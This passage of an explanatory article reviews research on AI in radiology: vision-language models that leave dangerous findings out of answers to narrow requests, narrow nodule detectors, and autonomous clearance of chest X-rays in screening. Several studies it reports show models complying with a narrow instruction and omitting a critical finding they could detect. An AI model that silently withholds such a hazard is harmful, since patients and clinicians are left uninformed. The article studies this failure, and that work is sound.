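On 24 descriptions without a critical finding, the second reader raised three false alerts, though it did not invent an emergency in any of them. At that rate, if one scan in 100 contained an unrequested emergency, 10,000 scans would produce 100 real alerts and about 1,240 false ones. Unnecessary alerts can also harm patients. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that many incidental findings, meaning those outside the purpose of the examination, need no action but can lead to worry and unnecessary care.

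A finding is much easier to recover from text, which states it in a sentence, than from a scan. Even when given an open request, a model may not report what its image features contain. In *Closing the Perception–Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions*, Lee, Janizek and Hong (2026) trained a VLM to write complete reports on chest CT scans. Its reports scored a macro F1 of 0.39 on 18 kinds of finding. A small classifier trained on the same model's visual tokens scored 0.60, so the tokens contained much of the information missing from the reports. One patient's report described a normal examination, although the classifier had found lung nodules and calcified arteries.

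A second version of the model had to answer yes or no for each of the 18 findings before writing a report. Its reports scored 0.63, as high as a classifier using the model's visual tokens. Without extra weight on "yes" answers during training, the model became more precise but found fewer abnormalities. The method covers only the 18 listed findings, whereas Shin's open-ended reader could in principle flag anything.

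### How much weight the tests can bear

Shin is the paper's only author. Two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers instead of a radiologist, and both were also among the models tested. Their almost perfect agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Excluding Haiku's verdicts on its own answers changed no rate by more than five percentage points. Deciding whether an answer mentions a star is fairly easy, so the grading is a smaller worry than the materials.

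The image set amounts to eight X-rays with artificial objects on them. The 64 written scans combine eight nodules with eight critical findings, so they vary much less than 64 separate cases would. Allowing for this, Shin puts the range for GPT-4o's 8% at 0% to 23%, still far below 100%. In a pilot on real X-rays, models made some similar omissions. One model, for example, described an enlarged heart when asked an open question but left it out when counting ribs. But the graders disagreed too often about real findings for Shin to measure the effect.

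Newer models, such as GPT-6.1, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, have replaced the ones Shin tested. Shin's results can't be used to predict how the newer models will do, because companies' models differed so much. The contrast between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 suggests that the gap depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. Greater size or reasoning ability did not reliably close it.

### Is the model only following instructions?

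One objection to comparing the models with people who miss a gorilla is that a model that gives a rib count when asked for one has done as it was told, which is different from failing to notice something. Shin replies that an instruction causes the human error too, since viewers miss the gorilla because someone told them to count passes. In both cases the instruction narrows what people and models report, and the model's answer to the open question shows that it could have reported the object.

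The reply works as an argument about safety, since the patient is in the same danger whatever the reason for the omission, but it is weaker as a comparison with people. Simons and Chabris asked their viewers afterwards whether they had seen a gorilla, and the ones who had missed it said no. Shin did not ask the models a follow-up question after they counted the ribs. Under Shin's scoring, every viewer who wrote down only the number of passes would have counted as blind to the gorilla.

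Other evidence also points to obedience. In the text test, the prompt stated the finding outright. Opus 4.8 wrote that it could not "ethically ignore" the finding despite the nodule-only request, which frames the choice as a conflict between two duties. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested six models on 643 cases in which the request had an unstated conflict with the image, such as a reference to an object that wasn't there. According to Shin's summary, the models tended to comply without raising the problem, but explicit prompting showed that they could detect it.

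Still, a narrow question seems to affect a model's internal processing as well as the wording of its answer. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, estimated which words the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B were closest to just before it answered. They asked about three objects in each of 100 photographs, one at a time. In the later layers, the name of the object in question usually ranked above the other two, a pattern that was nearly absent in the early layers. In one example, the model answered "cup" both to a direct question and to an instruction to ignore the book and name the other object, but the word "book" was much less accessible after the instruction to ignore it. So the task may weaken an object's influence inside the model before the model selects its answer. The study tested one small model with harmless objects, and it doesn't show that the model would fail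 to report the book after a follow-up question.

The evidence on humans is also less clear-cut than it used to be. Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, reports new evidence that people who miss an object can still have some awareness of it.

The right fix depends on the cause. If the models leave objects out mainly because they are following the instruction, a standing instruction to mention anything dangerous might be enough and would be easy to add. Shin's experiments didn't test a narrow task with such an instruction added. If the task instead weakens the models' internal record of everything else, a separate second pass is safer.

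### Programs with only one question

A nodule detector has no prompt to broaden. It only marks and scores nodules, so a dangerously widened aorta in the same scan won't appear in its output. Shin's definition doesn't apply to it, because it can't be asked an open question for comparison. Shin proposes certifying narrow systems only if they report unrequested hazards at some fixed fraction of the rate they achieve when asked openly. A nodule detector's open rate is zero, so it would pass by reporting nothing.

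Medical programs with longer lists of findings still can't report anything outside those lists, just as street-scene networks with no class for a pallet can't report one. The commercial program in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* reports ten findings on chest X-rays, including nodules, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, but not a broken rib. The software in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* was not trained to detect an enlarged heart, so a clear result from one program doesn't mean the same as a clear result from the other. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* evaluated a program in clinical use that covers 16 features on chest and abdominal CT. Its clinically important errors were rare, and most were missed focal lesions, which are abnormalities confined to one spot.

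### Misses in hospitals and screening programmes

A radiologist can notice findings outside the program's narrow list, and the program can catch what the radiologist overlooks. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covered 3,902 emergency examinations, 176 of which showed bleeding inside the skull. The programs flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, including eight that the second radiologist also missed.

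This arrangement depends on the radiologist searching beyond the program's marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, many readers of the scans assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss.

The risk is greater when the software decides which scans nobody needs to read. *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* ran a nodule detector on 990 scans. The detector missed 23 lesions that the study had classed as positive or intermediate and underrated six more, though newer criteria would class all 29 as negative. It missed none of the cancers that doctors treated during the study. Letting the program clear scans could have cut the reading work by an estimated 49%. But the comparison concerned nodules, so it can't show how many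 of the scans the program would have cleared contained something else that a radiologist would have reported.

Chest X-ray programs that sort normal from abnormal have a broader task, and screening services have tried them on a large scale. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies, three of which covered more than half a million X-rays each.

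| Study location | X-rays cleared as normal | Abnormal ones among them | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, live screening | 315,491 | 290 | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa centres | 936,252 | 749 | 3.8% |
| India, several sites | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 33% |

In all three, about one in 1,000 cleared X-rays was abnormal. But the Indian program missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, and its clearances were reliable mainly because abnormalities were rare. Similarly, a program in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* found only three of the four collapsed lungs among 346 chest X-rays, yet 99.7% of its negative results for that condition were correct.

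The Russian figure of 0.1% is doubtful because it is based on the assumption that every X-ray the software held back was abnormal. That would make 45% of a screening population abnormal, while the review puts the usual share at 1% to 20%. If 5% were abnormal, the 290 misses would be about 1% of the abnormal X-rays. Vasilev also led the Russian study, and the review concludes that such systems are ready for clinical use.

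Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that British law currently requires a person to sign off each report. They point out that without a radiologist's report, hospitals can't find errors in the usual way, by comparing readings, and they suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software clears. The sample would have to be large. If one cleared X-ray in 1,000 is abnormal, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no abnormal X-rays. The radiologists would also need to look for findings that aren't on the software's list.
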